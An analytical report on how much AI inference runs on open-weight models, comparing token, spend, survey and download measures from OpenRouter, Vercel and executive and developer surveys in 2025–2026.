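# The share of AI inference run on open-weight models, and what it means for security governance

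## What open-weight models are and how their use is counted

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can have hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with the weights, a description of the model's structure and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through its own service or through companies it licenses. Some companies develop both kinds. OpenAI published the weights of its GPT-OSS models but withholds those of its main GPT line, and Google publishes the weights of Gemma but not those of Gemini.

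Researchers and hobbyists took up open-weight models early, while businesses mostly paid for closed ones. That pattern changed in 2026 on at least one service, a gateway run by Vercel, a US company that hosts web applications. The gateway passes customers' requests to many different models and records the traffic. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reported that open-weight models processed 56% of the text on the gateway in August 2026, up from less than 10% in December 2025, but accounted for only 14% of the estimated spending.

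Those figures come from one gateway, a small and probably unusual sample, so they leave open how much of the world's AI work runs on open-weight models. They also raise the question of what the use of these models means for the people who defend computer systems. A company that runs a closed model can log requests, refuse harmful ones and close the accounts of customers who abuse the service. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer seeing how it is used. They can also retrain it to weaken its safeguards (the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests), and the developer cannot recall the copies.

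### Tokens, inference and production use

AI use is usually measured in tokens, small pieces of text that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, while training sets the model's weights. When a language model runs, software splits the user's text into tokens, and the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. The operator can therefore count the input and output tokens exactly, and most sellers charge per million tokens.

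*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, separates prompt tokens, which the user sends, from completion tokens, which the model generates. It counts reasoning tokens, the intermediate working that some models write before they answer, as part of the completion, so a ten-word question can use thousands of tokens if the model reasons at length. Different models also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so token counts are only roughly comparable between models.

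Agents use the most tokens. An AI agent is a program in which a model takes a series of actions, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. The program usually resends the task's history to the model at each step, so in a fifty-step task the model reads the early material about fifty times. Sellers often charge less for repeated text, but the tokens still count towards volume. A new agent model can raise token totals sharply even if the number of people using AI stays the same. For example, Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI designed for long agent tasks, used many times more tokens per request than its predecessor.

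Production use means use inside a working product or business process rather than a trial. Vercel describes the traffic on its gateway as coming from production applications, but a token count alone cannot distinguish a bank's document system from an engineer's experiment. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models kept their gains beyond the first weeks after a release, and took this as a sign of production use. That inference is reasonable for coding tools but weaker elsewhere, because the same study found creative roleplay unusually popular, and people who chat with a fictional character every evening also produce steady traffic.

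### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Claude Fable 5.2, which the US company Anthropic released in November 2026, is a closed model. Customers send text to Anthropic, or to a cloud company that Anthropic has licensed, and receive text back. They never hold the weights, and Anthropic can change, restrict or withdraw the model.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the model. Other developers set narrower terms. Meta's licences for its Llama models, for example, require the very largest companies to ask for separate permission. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* treats openness as a spectrum because a developer can release or withhold each component of a model and set different terms for each.

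A fully open-source model comes with much more than weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that approves open-source software licences, published a definition of open-source AI under which users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. For those freedoms to mean anything, the definition holds, the developer must supply three things:

- the parameters;
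- the complete code used to train and run the model;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer does not have to release data it has no right to share, but it must describe that data, including where it came from and how it was filtered. The best-known models of this type are the Olmo family from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit that publishes its training data and code along with the weights. A permissive licence on the weights is not enough to meet the standard. The MIT licence on GLM 5.2, for example, covers the files that Z.ai chose to release and does not oblige it to release any others.

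Few usage statistics distinguish open-source from open-weight models. Aubakirova and colleagues label a model "open source" if its weights are publicly available, which is the definition of open-weight. Lambert and Brand (2026) use several terms in *The ATOM Report*, a survey of the spread of open language models, but say that "open-weight" is the most precise because they count any published weights, whatever the licence. In market figures, "open-source AI" nearly always means open-weight models.

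Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only the weights, which are enough to run and retrain it. The missing data and code matter more to someone who wants to check a model before relying on it. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) argues that users who lack the data and code may be unable to fully audit or secure a model. They can still test how it behaves, which is nearly all they could do with a closed model.

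Counts of open-weight use leave out closed products built on open-weight models. A company can download an open-weight model, train it further on its own data and sell the result without publishing the new weights. Usage records list that product under the seller's name, although most of its ability came from a public model.

### Three routes to the user, and the records they leave

The simplest way to use an open-weight model is to buy access from the company that made it. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax all sell access to their own models, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The developer runs the hardware, so it can see the text that passes through its machines. It must also count tokens to bill customers, so it knows how much each account uses. A Chinese developer may well keep these records in China. Outsiders learn what the records contain only if the developer publishes something.

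Because the weights are public, other companies can also download them and sell access to the model. These companies, called hosts, include large cloud providers and inference specialists. A US firm can therefore use a Chinese laboratory's model on American servers under an American contract. Only the host has the billing records. The developer may not know which customers use its model and cannot close their accounts. Each host sees only its own customers, so nobody knows the total use of a popular model.

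A gateway can pass requests to either kind of seller, keeping a second record of each one. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, OpenRouter logs the time of each request, the model, the company that served it, the number of tokens and technical details such as whether the model called outside tools. The researchers had no access to the text itself. These logs are the most detailed public evidence of which models people choose, but they cover only customers who buy through a gateway. Many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the big clouds, as JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* pointed out, and gateways do not record that traffic.

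Self-hosting, in which users download the weights and run the model on hardware they own or rent, leaves the fewest records of use. Users' own logs, if they keep any, are the only record of tokens. A cloud company that rents out the machines can bill for the hours without knowing which model ran on them. The only public record is the download, most often from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

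Download counts are a poor guide to use. Lambert and Brand define a download as any request to Hugging Face's file servers, by a person or a program. A company that fetches a model once and serves thousands of employees from its own copy may count as a single download, while an automated testing system that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds a year. Because the public counts are rough, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a history of downloads from the site, relied on internal figures from which Hugging Face had removed duplicates. Users can also get models elsewhere, such as from the Chinese site ModelScope.

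The routes also differ in who could intervene if something went wrong. A developer or a host can act against a customer, but a self-hosted model has no outside operator who could do so.

### Why one market gives many figures

Public debate uses at least six measures of "share" or "adoption", often without saying which.

| Measure | What it counts | Who can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Token share | Tokens that open-weight models read and write, out of all tokens in the same traffic | Gateways, hosts, developers |
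| Request share | Separate calls to a model, however long or short | Gateways, hosts, developers |
| Spend share | Money that customers pay, or would pay at list prices | Gateways, sellers, payment companies |
| Customer share | Organisations that use at least one open-weight model | Gateways, surveys |
| Workload share | Distinct jobs, such as sorting incoming email, that run on an open-weight model | Mostly surveys |
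| Downloads | Requests for a model's files | Hugging Face and similar sites |

The open-weight share of AI use depends on what is counted. In one month, a hypothetical company's help-desk chatbot handles 90,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each on a closed model, and its contract-review tool handles 1,000 requests of 10,000 tokens each on the same model. Its coding agent makes 9,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each to an open-weight model. The closed model costs $9 per million tokens and the open-weight model costs 25 cents. The open-weight model then accounts for 90% of the company's tokens, 9% of its requests, 20% of its spending and one of its three workloads. The company counts as a customer of both kinds of model, so customer shares can add up to more than 100%.

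Suppose the company now buys all its inference through a gateway, then moves the coding agent to its own servers. The agent does the same work, but the gateway no longer records any open-weight use by this customer. Hugging Face's download count may rise by one, and the money goes to the hardware supplier.

Price explains most of the distance between token share and spend share. If open-weight models process a fraction *s* of the tokens, and a closed token costs on average *r* times as much as an open-weight one, then

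open-weight spend share = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

Vaughan-Nichols calculated from Vercel's August data that *r*, the ratio of closed to open-weight average price per token, was about 7.8. At that ratio, open-weight models' 56% share of tokens amounts to 14% of spending. The ratio shifts as customers change models. If they move from a very cheap open-weight model to a more expensive one, the open-weight share of spending rises even if they process the same amount of text. Vercel prices every request at the developer's published rate, so its spending figures don't reflect private discounts.

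Short requests have the opposite effect. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that "decision models", a growing class that sorts items or picks among options instead of writing text, make up a large part of the requests on Vercel's gateway. Because their answers are brief, they account for a much larger share of requests than of tokens. Customer counts and spending differ for another reason: a few buyers spend far more than the rest. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), based on records from a US company that handles business payments, found that a tiny fraction of firms supplies most of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Thousands of small firms could therefore switch to open-weight models and barely change those models' share of spending.

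The best measure depends on the question. Tokens come closest to measuring the volume of computation, though a wasteful agent uses more of them than an efficient one for the same task. Workloads are closer to what people mean by "work", but survey respondents may count the same work differently. For defenders, customer counts may be more informative than either, because every organisation that runs a model has something to protect. Market share is of little use for judging attackers, because a criminal group needs only one copy of a model.

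The measured open-weight share of the same traffic can vary with how that traffic is classified. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) calculates its token and spend shares by counting as open-weight only the traffic to four developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. This excludes tokens from Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's GPT-OSS when another host serves them. Vercel calls the method conservative. Its figure for enterprise customers instead counts open-weight models regardless of who serves them.

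Usage shares can also mislead when readers mistake the total they are measured against. Lambert and Brand calculate regional token shares from OpenRouter's ten most-used open models each month, so their figure for Chinese models is a share of open-weight traffic, though it could be mistaken for a share of all AI use. Mozilla's announcement of its 2026 *State of Open Source AI* report compared open models' share of "real-world AI usage" with their much smaller share of revenue. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, which examined the report, the usage figure matches token counts on OpenRouter in late 2025, while the revenue figure covers May to September of that year, when the open-weight share of activity was lower. The announcement seems to have compared figures from two different periods and presented usage on one marketplace as all AI use.

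## Traffic records from two model gateways

OpenRouter and Vercel both publish summaries of their gateway traffic, and both show open-weight models going from a minority of tokens to a majority during 2026. Each company handles only a small part of the world's inference. Both also earn money when customers spread their work over many models, which gives them a reason to publicise switching.

### OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens

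Aubakirova and colleagues analysed records of billions of requests, totalling more than 100 trillion tokens. Three of the five authors worked at OpenRouter and two at Andreessen Horowitz, a US venture capital firm. At the time, OpenRouter offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers, and more than half of its use came from outside the United States. The records go back about two years, but most of the analysis of individual models covers the 13 months from 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. The researchers added up the tokens that each model read and wrote each week, then split the total between closed models, open-weight models from China and open-weight models from elsewhere. They counted a model as Chinese if its developer was in mainland China, Taiwan or Hong Kong.

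To learn what people used the models for without reading the text, the researchers relied on a sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses, which OpenRouter ran through a Google text classifier. The classifier reads up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and returns topics, such as programming or roleplaying games, with confidence scores. The researchers ignored topics that scored below 0.5. The sample includes only customers who agreed to share data in return for lower prices, so it probably overrepresents price-sensitive customers. The 1,000-character limit may also make the classifier mislabel agents' requests, because their prompts often begin with lengthy standing instructions and reach the task later. These problems affect the findings about topics, but the open-weight shares are more reliable because they come from the request logs.

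Open-weight models processed about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. The share of weekly tokens processed by Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged only 13.0% over the whole period because most of the growth came in the second half of 2025. Open-weight models from other countries averaged 13.7%, and closed models from outside China averaged about 70%.

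On these numbers, Chinese models appear to have taken some of their traffic from other open-weight models. In a week when Chinese models processed nearly 30% of tokens and all open-weight models together processed about a third, the others, including Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models, would have shared only a few percentage points, far below their average of 13.7%. Open-weight models as a group therefore gained less on OpenRouter in 2025 than the rise of Chinese models suggests.

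The study also found that open-weight traffic became less concentrated. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, processed more than half of all open-weight tokens. A year later, no single model had more than a quarter, and five to seven models shared most of the traffic. DeepSeek still had the largest total for the period, at 14.4 trillion tokens, compared with 5.6 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen and 4.0 trillion for Llama.

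Aubakirova and colleagues concluded that the open-weight share had reached an equilibrium at "roughly 30%". The evidence for this was weak even at the time, because the share had risen through most of the period and might not stay at a level it had only just reached. Their more durable argument was that companies keep closed models for difficult or regulated work and use open-weight models where cost and customisation matter more. That division could hold at almost any token share, since it does not determine how many tokens each kind of work will need.

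### From a third of tokens to three fifths

Open-weight models accounted for about 60% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens and 26% of spending by the autumn of 2026, according to an article for finance executives by Peter Walker, the company's head of insights. Their share of tokens had nearly doubled in under a year. Total traffic grew much faster, from about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 164 trillion in late September 2026, which is more than the 100 trillion tokens in the title of the 2025 study.

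Most of the new traffic comes from agents. According to Walker, agents passed humans as the main source of tokens on 6 February 2026. By late September agents used about 131 trillion tokens a week and humans about 18 trillion. Hosts cache, or store, the results of processing the history that agents resend, and usually charge a small fraction of the normal price for the cached text. Among the newest models on OpenRouter, 88% of agent traffic came from the cache, compared with 55% for models launched in spring 2025.

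Many of the tokens behind the 60% figure are therefore text that a model had already processed, which takes the host far less computation than new text. Walker does not give separate cache rates for open-weight and closed models. The 60% overstates open-weight models' share of the computing if agents on those models reuse more text than agents on closed ones, and understates it if they reuse less.

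Open-weight models also improved over this period. Tunguz (2026), in *model release exhaustion*, compared models' scores on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The best open-weight model scored 47.5% as high as the best model of any kind in the first thirteen weeks Tunguz tracked, and 70.9% as high in the last thirteen. The gap was smallest in the week of 25 May 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro reached about 80% of the top score. Customers also accepted models well short of the best. In the week of 10 August, the top-ranked models that together carried about 80% of tokens in OpenRouter's rankings had a token-weighted average score about 23% below the leading model's.

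Over the same 20 months, the average price of a million tokens on OpenRouter fell from 77 cents to 14 cents. At 14 cents, 164 trillion tokens a week cost about $23 million, and open-weight models' 26% share comes to about $6 million.

Small technology companies seem to have moved to cheap models faster than large organisations. Walker looked at customers that had spent at least $100 on the platform in September 2025. Among startups built around AI, token use grew 18-fold and spending 5.1-fold, so the average price per token fell by about 72%. Among large organisations, token use grew 5.1-fold and spending 2.4-fold, so the average price fell by about 53%. Some of the decline comes from caching and cheaper closed models, so it is an imperfect measure of the move to open-weight models.

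Models from Chinese laboratories processed about two thirds of the open-weight tokens. Chinese open-weight models therefore handled about 40% of all OpenRouter traffic, and other open-weight models about 20%. Both shares are well above their averages in the 2025 study, although the Chinese share has grown much more.

Comparisons between Chinese and American models need more care. Ratios from OpenRouter's public rankings, like Lambert and Brand's regional shares, cover only the top-ranked models. A short list misses more of the market than it once did, because the number of models processing more than a trillion tokens a week rose from 3 to 27 in the six months to autumn 2026. These ratios can also jump when one model enters the top ten, even if customers as a whole have barely changed which models they use.

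### Vercel's monthly index

The first edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026), published in May, covered seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams. The gateway was then processing tens of trillions of tokens a month. Clubic reported that the total had passed 100 trillion a month by the November edition. That is about a seventh of OpenRouter's volume.

The table combines Vercel's indices for April to July with press accounts of later editions. The August figures come from TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology news site, and from Vaughan-Nichols. The December and September figures come from Banyan Hill, a publisher of investment newsletters that reproduced a Vercel chart. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

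| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of a closed token, as a multiple of an open-weight token |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2026 | 11%, later given as 13% | under 4% | – |
| June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |
| September 2026 | just over 71% | about 23% | about 8 |

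Growth was uneven even within a month. On 22 August open-weight models processed 62% of the day's tokens, a record, according to Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch. A US export-control order kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the gateway for the second half of June, which probably lowered closed models' totals slightly that month.

Closed-model use also grew as the open-weight share rose. Vercel reported that total volume grew 59% in July. Given the June and July shares, open-weight tokens roughly doubled that month, while closed tokens grew by about 43%.

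### The two figures for April

Vercel counted open-weight traffic for June and July under a conservative rule covering only four developers that serve their own models. A customer who runs a DeepSeek model through an American host therefore adds to the gateway's total but not to its open-weight share, so the published shares for those months are probably too low.

Vercel's June and July indices both put the open-weight share in April at 11%, but TechCentral.ie's account of the September index gives 13%. Vercel warns that it may revise earlier months. In the June and July editions, it said revisions would come "as data completes", while in the August edition it said they would come as it updated its methodology.

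A change in the counting rule may explain the higher figure. In the first index, Google had 38% of April's tokens, Anthropic 26%, OpenAI 13% and xAI 10%, which leaves about 13% for all other companies combined. If open-weight models had 13%, they would take up that entire remainder and leave nothing for smaller closed developers. The figures are easier to reconcile if Vercel now counts Gemma and GPT-OSS as open-weight, since its chart of companies would include their tokens under Google and OpenAI.

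There is also evidence against this explanation, because a broader rule should have raised the July figure as well as April's, and Vaughan-Nichols still gives July as 36% in an article on the September index. But that figure might come from the earlier edition, and rounding in the four company shares could account for a point or two. The two-point difference in April hardly matters by itself, but if Vercel did broaden the rule between the July and August figures, some of the jump from 36% to 56% came from the change in counting.

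Banyan Hill's 7% for December is consistent with Vaughan-Nichols's "less than 10%". A two-point revision is too small to change the direction of a series that rose by more than 60 points. The month-to-month changes after July are less certain than the overall rise.

Vercel reported that about one in eight of its gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, regardless of who hosted the model. Open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens that month, so most of that volume must have come from smaller customers or a minority of heavy users.

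### What the price gap does to spending

The formula that links token share to spend share also works in reverse. If open-weight models have a fraction *s* of the tokens and a fraction *p* of the spending, the price ratio is

*r* = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *p*) / *p*]

The last column of the table comes from this formula, and August's shares give the ratio of 7.8 that Vaughan-Nichols calculated.

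Open-weight models' share of spending can rise because customers send them more text or because customers choose more expensive ones. In July, price was the main cause. If closed tokens had still cost ten times as much as open-weight tokens, as in June, the growth in volume would have raised the open-weight spend share from about 4% to a little over 5%. It reached 8.6% because customers took up two higher-priced open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. Vercel attributes more than 90% of the increase in spend share to those two developers.

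In August and September, the open-weight share of spending rose from 8.6% to about 23% because the open-weight share of tokens nearly doubled. The price gap widened again, which would have reduced the spending share if token shares had stayed the same.

According to TechCentral.ie, the average price per token on the gateway fell 23.2% in August. The fall almost certainly came from customers moving work to open-weight models. Combining it with the July and August shares implies that the average open-weight token became about 20% cheaper, while the average closed token became about 5% more expensive. If customers had kept July's division between the two kinds of model, the overall average would have risen by about 3%. These are estimates because the published shares are rounded.

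At September's price ratio, open-weight models would need about 89% of Vercel's tokens to account for half of its spending. On OpenRouter, where Walker's figures of 60% and 26% imply a price ratio of about 4.3, they would need about 81%. The difference probably comes from the models each gateway's customers choose. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, while Walker found that customers paid between 43% and 89% less than the list-price equivalent for three popular open-weight models. If OpenRouter's spending data reflect discounts like these, the price gap between open-weight and closed models should be wider there than on Vercel. It is narrower, which suggests that OpenRouter's customers use more expensive open-weight models, cheaper closed ones, or both.

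The ratio between the average prices of closed and open-weight models can also change when no developer changes a price. In July, for example, 85% of OpenAI's extra volume on Vercel's gateway went to GPT-5-Nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level. Shifts in usage like this lower the average price of closed models and narrow the gap with open-weight ones.

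### Which work moved

Vercel sorts its traffic by type of application. In April open-weight models had their largest shares in consumer products and software building, where customers tend to pay least per token. MiniMax processed 10% of the tokens in software building. Back-office agents, which handle administrative work such as processing records, ran mostly on Anthropic's models.

The change came in May with two models from DeepSeek, V4 Flash and V4 Pro. V4 Flash cost 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens, between a twentieth and a fiftieth of the price of comparable Anthropic models. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May. Vercel argues that price alone could not have moved so much traffic in a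 month, and that customers who tested the models must have found them good enough to use. This is plausible, because earlier low-priced models on the gateway had not gained nearly as much share.

Coding agents were the first large group to move. In May DeepSeek processed 49% of coding agents' tokens for 4% of the cost. Anthropic processed 28% of the tokens for 70% of the cost, so its average token cost about 30 times as much as DeepSeek's. By July DeepSeek's share of coding tokens had fallen to a little under a third, and Anthropic was collecting more than four fifths of what customers spent on coding.

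In July the largest shift was in personal assistants, where Google's share of tokens fell by more than half in a month and DeepSeek's more than tripled. Between April and July, Google's share of all the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% to 11%, while DeepSeek's rose to about a quarter. Anthropic's share was 26% in April and 30% in July. Most of Google's traffic had gone to its low-priced Gemini Flash models, and open-weight models took much of their added share from these. Up to July, open-weight models had mostly replaced cheap closed models.

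Customers who wanted to spend less on Anthropic's most expensive models often stayed with the company. In August, nine in ten teams that used Claude Fable 5 cut back on it. The most common replacement was Claude Opus 5, at about half the price per token. Anthropic still accounted for 64% of spending on the gateway that month.

That seems to have changed by October. Clubic reported that Anthropic's share of spending had halved since December, to about 32%, while OpenAI's had risen from about 9% to nearly 15%. If both press accounts are right, Anthropic lost about half its share in two months. Open-weight models may have taken much of that spending, but Clubic did not report their share for October, and closed developers also released new models in those two months. Image and video services, which had their best month on the gateway in October, may also have taken some of the share. Vercel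 could also have changed its method.

The breakdown by task is inconsistent. Vercel's text describes back-office work as expensive per token because mistakes there are costly. But in the April index, back-office agents accounted for 15% of tokens and only 6% of spending, which would make them cheaper per token than average. For June, Vercel reported almost the reverse, with 5% of tokens and 14% of spending. Vercel may have swapped two columns in the first edition. The task figures can show large movements, such as DeepSeek's in May, but small differences between categories are weak evidence.

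### DeepSeek, discounts and fast switching

DeepSeek accounted for almost all of the rise in the open-weight share on Vercel's gateway between April and July. Its share of tokens grew from less than 1% to about 25%, while the combined share of the other open-weight developers was about 10% in April, a little over 6% in June and about 11% in July. One DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, processed nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens in July, 70% more than the next model. DeepSeek took some of its early share from other open-weight developers. For example, MiniMax's share of coding traffic dropped sharply when V4 arrived.

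This makes the series sensitive to one company's pricing decisions, so the early growth on Vercel's gateway is weak evidence of demand for open-weight models in general. The use of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 is better evidence, because customers paid more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token for them. GLM 5.2's daily volume grew about 50-fold in the two weeks after its release in June.

OpenRouter's traffic is less concentrated. According to Tunguz, DeepSeek lost its early lead to MiniMax and Kimi models in late 2025 and early 2026. Later releases from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and the MiMo family changed the order again. Over eight quarters, the top developer on OpenRouter, counting both open-weight and closed models, changed five times, and the leader's share of tokens fell from about 40% to 21%.

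Discounts can also affect the open-weight share. Until 11 August 2026, Vercel offered DeepSeek V4 Flash at 90% off to Pro plan customers who chose Novita, a company that hosts the model. The offer overlapped with the month when open-weight models passed half of the gateway's tokens. Under the rule in Vercel's July index, tokens served by Novita would not count as open-weight, so they would slightly lower the open-weight share by adding to the total. If Vercel had begun to count every open-weight model regardless of host, the discount would have raised the share. Either way, the discount would not lower the recorded spending per token, because Vercel uses list prices. The discount cannot account for the whole change, because it expired well before the end of the month and the open-weight share kept rising in September.

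Customers of both gateways switch models often. On Vercel's gateway, a customer can change model by editing one line of code. Of the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their traffic to different models. Four fifths of July's tokens ran on models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. Large customers switch easily because they already use many models. In April, teams that sent more than 10 million requests a month regularly used an average of 35 models.

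By November the pace had increased. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reported Vercel's finding that a typical model reaches peak use within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. Clubic reported that more than half of requests went to models less than two months old, up from fewer than three in ten. Within a month of a model's peak, three quarters of the teams that had used it had switched to another. Of those, four in five chose a newer model and six in ten chose a different developer.

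Clubic reasonably cautions that people choose a gateway largely because it makes switching models easy, so gateway customers probably switch more than others do. A company that has signed a yearly contract with one developer, or built its product around one model's behaviour, would find switching harder. A shift towards open-weight models in the gateway records may therefore come later elsewhere, or not at all.

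Because users can switch models quickly, the gains could also reverse. OpenAI and Anthropic have released much cheaper models in recent months, and Walker says OpenAI's Luna and Anthropic's Haiku are good enough for many routine tasks. Open-weight models gained much of their traffic in routine work, so these cheaper closed models compete for the same customers. As of September 2026, they had not yet stopped the rise in open-weight use.

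### Where a model was built and where it runs

On OpenRouter, companies headquartered in the United States served 44% of the tokens that customers sent to Chinese-built models. If Chinese open-weight models carry about 40% of the marketplace's tokens, then about 18% of all its tokens went to Chinese models hosted by American companies. About 22% went to Chinese models hosted by others, including the Chinese developers and companies in third countries. These figures are rough because Walker's 44% may also cover a few closed Chinese models.

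A host's servers may be outside the country where it has its headquarters, as when an American company runs a model in a data centre in Singapore or a Chinese company rents machines in Virginia. The 44% is the share of this traffic that goes through companies under American jurisdiction, which US authorities can more easily reach with an order or a request for records.

Vercel has not published a comparable figure, but its counting rule allows a rough estimate. The four developers it counted through July are all Chinese, and the rule includes only the models they serve themselves. If Vercel applied the rule as described, 36% of its tokens in July went directly to services run by Chinese developers. On OpenRouter, the share that went to Chinese-built models on any non-American host was about 22% in the autumn. Vercel's gateway customers appear to have bought directly from developers more often,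 perhaps because DeepSeek's own price was so low.

Customers who worry about sending data to China can often switch hosts and keep the same model. About 77% of requests on OpenRouter go to models that more than one company serves. The number of model-host combinations carrying traffic rose from about 330 at the start of 2026 to 1,342. A bank that wants a cheap Chinese model but needs an American contract can usually choose among several companies that compete on price, speed and reliability.

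The choice of host also determines what records exist. For models that make up 93% of OpenRouter's tokens, customers can choose a host that promises not to store their text. Finance and legal departments commonly require this. A host that honors that promise has no stored prompts to search if someone later asks whether a customer used the model to plan an attack.

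## Surveys, company disclosures and download counts

Gateway records miss companies that buy directly from a model's developer or run models on their own machines. Researchers can look for evidence of what those companies use in surveys, company announcements, and indirect traces such as file downloads. The results vary widely. Developers in one 2026 survey used open-weight models more often than closed ones, while an estimate published the same year put open-weight models at 4% of US companies' spending on models.

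### Developers use open models more than they deploy them

In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% of them used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

Closed models led in production. Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. The gap is smaller across the whole sample because more developers used open models. Multiplying each percentage by the share of developers who used that type of model shows that about 40% of everyone surveyed ran an open model in production and about 45% ran a closed one. That is a gap of about 5 points, compared with 12 in SlashData's headline.

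The gap widens with company size. Among the 954 professional developers in the sample, the production rate for closed models was 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 employees and 73% at those with more than 1,000. The rates for open models were 53% and 57%. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* wrongly gave 73% and 57% as the shares of large enterprises that had adopted each kind of model. They are production rates among developers who already used that kind.

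SlashData argues that large companies would have overcome a lack of money or expertise, so the obstacle must be the tools for running open models. Developers' complaints partly support this. They most often mentioned deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure costs, and rarely mentioned model performance. But *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), an account of the full study on the Japanese technology site @IT, compares developers who had given up on open models with those who had kept them. The two groups differed most on poor performance, by 12 points, and almost as much on trouble fitting the models into existing systems. Performance seems to be a minor complaint overall but an important one for developers who leave.

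Large companies may also favour closed models for reasons that better tools would not change. Mozilla lists ready-made compliance certificates and a supplier that accepts contractual responsibility among the advantages of closed models.

Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so its finding that open models trail in production is more credible than it would be from a closed developer. Its announcement gives the sample as "950+ developers", which matches the professional subgroup, but the headline percentages come from all 1,494 respondents. The survey counts people, so a developer who uses one small model to sort messages weighs as much as one whose agents use billions of tokens. It is good evidence that open-weight models are common in production, but it cannot show what share of inference runs on them.

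The same is true of an earlier survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and the Mozilla Foundation. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* reported in 2025 that 63% of respondents' organisations used at least one open-source model, and 72% did in the technology industry.

### What executives report

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that worked with OpenRouter on the 100-trillion-token study, surveys executives at large companies about AI. In 2024 it wrote that open source was "booming". By January 2026, however, its survey showed that the preference for closed models had grown steadily since March 2024. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, reported that more than a third of 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue preferred closed models. The executives cited the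 fast improvement of closed models, a shortage of in-house AI staff and, to the firm's surprise, data security. They also said that the total costs of open and closed models were converging.

Andreessen Horowitz discloses that it has invested in OpenAI. An outside company chose the survey's respondents from its own database, and not at random, so companies advanced in AI may be overrepresented. The survey also took place before the release of the cheap DeepSeek V4 models. It asked about preference, which is a weak guide to use. Of the companies surveyed, 81% were using or testing at least three families of models, so a company that prefers closed models may well run an open one too.

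Capgemini, a French IT consulting firm, has surveyed executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion. In 2025 about three quarters of 1,607 executives preferred proprietary models, according to Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI*. In September 2026 Capgemini surveyed 500 executives in 10 countries, and nearly six in ten planned to use open-weight models more over the next year, according to Marchandon's Reuters report *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*. EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026) adds that Capgemini asked this question only of the 259 executives responsible for AI costs, strategy, technology or purchasing, so about 150 people gave this answer. Those 259 were probably better informed than the rest of the sample, but the question covered only the direction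 of change, so a company that expects to go from 1% open-weight use to 2% counts the same as one that expects to go from 10% to 60%.

The pressure behind these plans seems real, since 59% of the full sample said their AI spending had run significantly above budget or expectations, by 24% on average. Capgemini sells help with building AI into companies' systems, and companies that use many models probably need more of that help. Its study also put open-weight models at 72% of OpenRouter's tokens in September, well above Walker's figure of about 60% for the autumn. The two may have used different weeks or counted open-weight models differently.

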